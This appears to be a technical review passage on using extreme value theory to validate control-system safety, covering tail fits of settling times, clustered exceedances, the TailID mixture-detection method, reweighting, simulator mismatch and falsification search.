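*On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) tested a safety monitor for a fleet of automated cars in simulation, where the true collision rate can be found. The monitor uses extreme value theory to predict the collision rate from near-collisions, and withdraws the software if the predicted rate is too high. It stopped unsafe software much sooner than a monitor that waited for actual collisions. This use requires less accuracy than certifying a collision rate, since a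 rough estimate may be enough to show that software is unsafe.

### Predictive control and clustered exceedances

*Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* reports two simulated tests in which the researchers chose the distribution of the disturbances. The predictive controllers plan 12 steps ahead, apply the first planned input and then plan again at the next time step. To allow for disturbances, they keep a margin between the planned path and a safety limit. A fitted GPD determines the size of this margin.

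The disturbances follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail with a shape parameter of 1/3. For a linear system with a fixed linear feedback rule, the paper shows that the state's tail has the same shape parameter as the disturbances' tail. Better feedback can reduce the scale but cannot make the tail light. The disturbances in the 2024 study were bounded, so they could not cause a heavy tail in this way.

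In the first test, on the chemical process mentioned earlier, the controller with the fitted tail exceeded the temperature limit in 0.11% of time steps, against a target of 0.1%. That is about 44 violations in 40,000 simulated steps, four more than the target, which is well within chance. With a target of 1%, the rate was 0.97%, compared with 1.52% for a controller that assumed normally distributed disturbances.

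These results show that the GPD fits this tail well, but they hardly test extrapolation, because the researchers calculated the margins from 20,000 simulated prediction errors, about 20 of which should exceed the 0.1% level.

A limit on the rate per time step does not directly limit the chance of a violation somewhere in the next 12 steps. If the steps were independent, a 0.1% rate would give about a 1.2% chance. But a large disturbance can keep the temperature high for several steps, so violations tend to come in clusters. The extremal index θ measures this tendency. It is 1 if exceedances occur independently, and the average cluster contains 1/θ of them. If each step exceeds a high limit with probability ε, then over N steps:

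P(no exceedance) ≈ exp(−θNε)

To keep the chance of any exceedance at p, the controller therefore needs a rate per step of:

ε = −ln(1 − p)/(θN)

The dynamics determine θ. In the simplest case, the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor ρ at each step, and the paper's general formula becomes θ = 1 − ρ^(1/ξ). With ξ = 1/3 and ρ = 0.5, θ is 0.875 and clusters contain 1.1 exceedances on average. Raising ρ to 0.9 lowers θ to 0.27 and increases the average to 3.7.

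For the chemical process, the estimated θ was 0.92. Having at most a 0.1% chance of a violation over 12 steps requires a target rate of about 0.009% per step. When the researchers tested the resulting margins on two million new samples, the chance of at least one violation over the 12 steps fell from 1.2% to 0.15%. Accounting for clusters contributed very little to this improvement, because dividing the allowed risk equally among 12 independent steps would have given almost the same rate, 0.0083%.

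The result of 0.15% is still one and a half times the target. At that rate, two million samples would contain about 3,000 violations, so chance cannot explain the difference. Fewer than two of the 20,000 errors used for the fit should exceed the 0.009% level, so the method was extrapolating to the edge of its data here. It probably underestimated the tail somewhat, even though the disturbances had the kind of tail it assumes.

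The second system is a wheeled robot that has to pass an obstacle at a safe distance. In 300 simulated trips, the robot came too close in 32.3% of trips when the controller assumed normally distributed disturbances, and in 3.0% when it used a fitted tail. These rates are per trip, so they cannot be compared directly with the target of 0.1% per time step. The estimated θ was 0.248, which means about four exceedances per cluster. With corrections for this clustering and for the 12-step horizon, the rate was 2.7%, or eight trips instead of nine, which is too small a difference to show that the corrections helped.

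Clustering does not affect settling times from simulations that draw a new starting state and new disturbances for every run. It could matter for a real machine that recovers repeatedly in the same weather, because if wind makes one recovery slow, the next few will probably be slow too. With θ = 0.248, the chance that none of the next m recoveries exceeds the m-run return level would be 78% instead of 37%. Standard confidence intervals would also be too narrow, because several slow recoveries in the same wind carry little more information than one. The analyst can keep only the slowest recovery from each cluster, as with storms in wave records.

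## What the sample can miss

A tail model that predicts new simulation runs well can still be badly wrong about the real machine. Some runs may be slow for a reason that did not affect any run in the sample, and the machine may encounter conditions that the simulator never produced.

### A region that no run hits

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a controller's starting states lead to an endless oscillation, and the settling times of all other runs have an exponential tail with a scale of 0.5 seconds, as in the earlier ball-and-beam example. About 90% of samples of 10,000 runs would miss the oscillation and look like samples from a controller without it. Threshold plots, goodness-of-fit tests and confidence intervals can't distinguish the two controllers from such samples, because they use only the observed settling times.

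The error grows as the analyst extrapolates further. The fitted 10,000-run return level is 18.6 seconds, 0.05 seconds below the true one. At 50,000 runs, the fitted level is 19.4 seconds and the true one is 19.8. At 100,000 runs, the fitted level is 19.8 seconds, give or take 1.3, and the true one is infinite.

Extrapolation works for ordinary slow runs because milder versions of them are common. If a controller occasionally takes 20 seconds to settle, it usually has many more runs of 17 or 18 seconds, and those runs show how fast the tail falls. The oscillation may have milder versions too, since runs that start just outside the region can be slow. But if the region is tiny, so is the strip of slow starts around it, and 10,000 runs will usually miss both. For a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once, you need about 300,000 runs, which take almost six hours of computing for the ball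 and beam.

The accurate but unreliable networks in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* controlled a simulated system with 64 state variables, based on an equation from fluid dynamics. The researchers measured each network's accuracy by comparing its output with the optimal output at 66,060 test points. In one simulation, the system followed the optimal path closely for about 15 time units and then became unstable.

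They trace the problem to the difference between typical and maximum error. The system is sure to stay near its target if the network's largest error anywhere in the region is small enough, but testing finds only the largest error at the test points. Their remedy was to build a standard linear controller into the network, so that the network only has to learn a correction. Every network built to either of the two new designs stabilised the system from all 100 starting states tested. For any one network, though, 100 successful runs show only that it fails from at most about 3% of such starting states.

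The failures in these experiments were probably much more common than 1 in 100,000, since 100 runs would have only a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure region that small. The experiments therefore do not show how often trained controllers have failure regions too small for 10,000 runs to find.

### When a few runs have a different cause

A few runs from a separate group can distort the fit if they appear in the sample. If those runs never settle, the analyst can estimate their share separately, as described earlier. If they settle late, they are harder to handle because their settling times look like ordinary data.

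Suppose 500 ball-and-beam runs exceed 15.5 seconds by an average of 0.5 seconds, with an exponential tail, and three more runs take 25 seconds because the ball gets stuck in an oscillation for a while. Fitting all 503 excesses with probability-weighted moments raises the shape parameter from 0 to 0.16. If 3 in 10,000 runs take about 25 seconds, and none take much longer, the 10,000-run and million-run return levels are both about 25 seconds. The fit gives 20.4 seconds for the 10,000-run level, which is too low, and 28.8 seconds for the million-run level, which is too high. An exponential tail fitted to the same runs gives 18.9 and 21.5 seconds, both too low.

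The analyst should replay the three runs to see what happened. If they have a separate cause, it is better to leave them out of the ordinary fit and estimate their frequency directly. With three such runs in 10,000, the 95% confidence interval for the group's share of all runs is about 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000. Three runs provide very little information about how slow that group can get.

### Detecting a second group with TailID

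The same problem occurs in program timing. Manau, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation*, simulated times, drawing 99% of them from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% from one with mean 20 and standard deviation 3. The sample passed the standard tests for changes over time and for dependence between values, including tests aimed at the extremes.

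An automatic rule then put the threshold below the slower group. The gap between the groups made the fitted GPD heavy-tailed, and its bounds at low probabilities were more than three times too high. An exponential fit gave bounds that were too low. The slower group was only 1% of the sample, but it would be about a fifth of a tail containing the largest 5%.

If the simulation runs are independent, a mixture should pass such tests, because every run has the same chance of belonging to the slow group and the runs are therefore identically distributed. The limit theorem still applies, but only above a threshold high enough to exclude almost all the ordinary runs.

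Manau and colleagues developed an algorithm called TailID to find where the slower group begins:

1. Choose a threshold by any standard method, and set aside the largest 5% of the values above it as candidates.
2. Fit a GPD to the rest of the tail and calculate a 99.99% confidence interval for the shape parameter.
3. Add the candidates back one at a time, starting with the smallest, and refit the shape each time.
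4. If the new shape is inside the previous interval, keep the value and update the interval. If it is outside, mark that value and all larger ones as inconsistent.

If no values are inconsistent, the analyst keeps the original fit. If more than 40 are, the analyst moves the threshold up to the first of them and refits the tail. If between 1 and 40 are, the advice is to collect more data or, if that is impossible, not to extrapolate.

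They tested TailID on five artificial mixtures. In the table, the shares and true shapes are those of the slower group.

| Type of distribution | Share of slower group | True shape | Fitted shape without TailID | Fitted shape with TailID | Inconsistent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, bounded | 1% | −0.50 | 0.26 | −0.27 | 18 |
| Weibull, bounded | 2% | −0.33 | 0.38 | −0.19 | 52 |
| Beta, bounded | 1% | −0.20 | 0.23 | −0.18 | 24 |
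| Beta, bounded | 3% | −0.50 | 0.02 | −0.51 | 28 |
| Exponential | 3% | 0 | 0.55 | Within 0.01 of 0 | 92 |

Without TailID, every generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) fit had a heavy tail, although none of the true tails was heavy. The fits were much closer to the true tails with TailID, though the GPD bound for the first mixture was slightly too low. An exponential tail above TailID's new threshold gave close upper bounds in all five cases. However, three of the mixtures had fewer than 40 inconsistent values, and TailID's rule is not to extrapolate from so few without more data.

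They also timed 2,790 random combinations of common AI operations, such as matrix multiplication, on the NVIDIA AGX Orin, a computer board used in cars. Only 39 combinations passed the standard tests. TailID found no inconsistent values in 5 of these, 1 to 40 in 9, and more than 40 in 25. But the effect on the bounds could be small. In one of the 25, the GPD estimate of the time exceeded once in 10,000 runs went from 0.7% too high to 0.04% too high, and the exponential estimate went from 0.3% too low to 0.1% too high.

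Some of these detections may be false alarms, because the width of TailID's confidence interval is proportional to the size of the shape estimate. The interval shrinks to nothing as the estimate approaches zero, even though real uncertainty remains. With 500 exceedances and an estimate of −0.01, the interval extends only 0.0017 to either side. Adding back one run that exceeds the threshold by six times the scale, which is normal for the slowest of 500, moves the estimate by about 0.014. This is a concern for the three neural controllers, whose fitted shapes all round to 0.0.

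Manau (2025) has released the *TailID* algorithm as an R package of the same name. Using it for settling times will usually take more than 10,000 runs. If 500 of 10,000 runs exceed the threshold, only 25 are candidates, too few for the algorithm to find more than 40 inconsistent runs. The sample must also include runs from the slow group. If that group makes up 1 in 100,000 runs, collecting 40 of them takes about four million runs on average, or more than three days of computing for the ball and beam.

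### Different starting states and disturbances

A sample may include every kind of slow run but in the wrong proportions. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan advise analysts to find out what conditions a program may meet in use and to make the test conditions match. Unlike their simulated ball and beam, a real one would probably start from some states much more often than others.

If the analyst knows the distribution of starting states in real use, reweighting the simulated runs can correct for its difference from the distribution in the simulation. As in importance sampling, each run's weight is the density of its starting state in real use divided by that state's density in the simulation.

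Suppose all the slow ball-and-beam runs start in one tenth of the box, but the real machine starts there half the time. Each slow run then gets a weight of 5. A settling time of 18.6 seconds, which one simulated run in 10,000 exceeds, becomes a time that one real run in 2,000 exceeds. The real 10,000-run return level equals the simulated 50,000-run level:

18.6 + 0.5 ln 5 = 19.4 seconds

If the machine starts in that part of the box only 1% of the time, the level falls to 17.5 seconds. With a shape parameter of +0.1 instead of zero, the same fivefold weight raises the level from 19.8 to 21.4 seconds.

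Reweighting cannot account for starting states outside the simulated box or reveal a region that the sample missed. If the machine starts in the oscillating region 1,000 times as often as the simulation does, one real run in 100 never settles, but reweighting cannot show this if no sampled run started there.

Small changes in the disturbances can have a much larger effect, because they add up over a run. The pendulum receives about 34 disturbances in 3.4 seconds. If each is equally likely to push either way, the chance that all 34 push the pendulum further from upright is about 1 in 17 billion. If each has a two-thirds chance of pushing that way, the chance is about 1 in 970,000. If the disturbances come from a steady wind whose direction is random for each run, the chance is 1 in 2.

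### Differences between the simulator and the machine

A larger sample makes the estimate more precise for the simulator but does not correct differences between the simulator and the real machine. If simulated ball-and-beam runs settle 5% faster than real ones, the real 10,000-run level is 19.5 seconds, which is above the published interval of 17.9 to 19.3 seconds. A million simulated runs would make the interval much narrower, but it would still not contain the real level.

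The numerical method can also cause errors. Without control or disturbances, TORA's cart should oscillate on its spring at a constant amplitude. With Euler's method and a time step of 0.02 seconds, the amplitude triples in 110 seconds, which is about how long the slowest TORA runs take to settle. The controller would have to remove this artificial energy too, so a simulator that used Euler's method would probably overestimate the settling times. The analyst can check for this error by repeating the slowest runs with a smaller time step or a more accurate method.

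Other differences need measurements on the machine. A real controller receives noisy measurements, acts after a short delay, and moves parts whose mass and friction differ from those in the model. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* lists delays, measurement noise and changed physical parameters among the conditions under which neural controllers need further testing.

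One way to allow for such differences is to add an error term to the model. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) models the next state as a neural network's prediction plus an error, under the assumption that an upper bound on the error is known. This suits a method that has to consider every possible error up to the bound. It is less suitable for random simulation, because errors drawn anew at each step tend to cancel out over a run, while a motor that is weaker than modelled stays weaker throughout. It is more realistic to draw the motor's strength once per run.

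### Searching for slow runs

Engineers can search for a hidden region instead of waiting for a random run to hit one. This is called falsification because the aim is to disprove a claim such as "the system always settles within 20 seconds". A program simulates a run, scores how close it came to breaking the claim, changes the starting state or disturbances, and tries again. Settling time is an awkward score because it changes abruptly. The system's greatest distance from the target after 20 seconds is a smoother score, since it can rise gradually before a run fails.

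Tsujio and colleagues combine such a search with reachability analysis. They study conventional control programs that choose between several branches at every time step, so the number of possible branch sequences grows exponentially with time. Their software calculates bounds on the system's behaviour for groups of sequences, discards the groups that are certainly safe, and searches the most suspicious of the rest. In tests on a water tank and a car engine, this sped up the search by up to 98%.

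A search can find a one-in-100,000 region in far fewer than 100,000 runs if the score rises as the search approaches it. Like multilevel splitting, a search can miss a region with a sharp edge, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

Runs found by a search do not belong in the tail fit, because the search selects for slowness. In the ball-and-beam example, about one random run in 160,000 takes longer than 20 seconds. If a search finds 50 such runs and the analyst adds them to the 10,000 random ones, the apparent rate is one in 201, about 800 times too high. Search runs are also not independent, since each builds on earlier ones.

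Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, did fit tails to search results, but their purpose was to decide when to stop searching. They searched for pairs of secret inputs that make a program do very different amounts of work, a difference that could let an attacker guess the secrets.

For a password check, an exponential tail was fitted after 3,226 tries. The predicted level for 1,000 tries was 43 instructions, with an interval from 36 to 50, but the next 1,000 tries included a difference of 84 instructions. The largest difference was also above the interval for 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tries, and fell inside it only for 20,000. Chance may explain part of this, because only 13 values were above the threshold. But a search that builds on its best results should also find larger differences as it continues. On nine larger Java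 programs, the predictions were instead too high, by 33% to 207% on average.

Baez and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are not independent. They assume the search becomes stable after a warm-up, and they resample blocks of consecutive results to preserve some of the dependence. They also say the model predicts the largest difference the current search is likely to find, not the largest possible one. For a controller, a similar fit would predict the progress of the search, not how often the machine settles slowly.

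Search results can still help decide where to sample next. Suppose a search finds a pendulum start that never settles. The analyst draws a small square around it, covering one thousandth of the allowed starting states, and simulates 10,000 new runs with random starts inside the square. If 100 of them never settle, the square contributes 1% of 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall probability of not settling. These runs take less than three minutes, while finding 100 such failures by plain simulation would take about 43 hours.

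This measures only the region that the search found. If 10,000 random runs from the rest of the box all settle, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate there is still 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the contribution of the square. Retraining the network to remove the known failures changes the closed loop everywhere, so the analyst then needs a new sample and a new fit.
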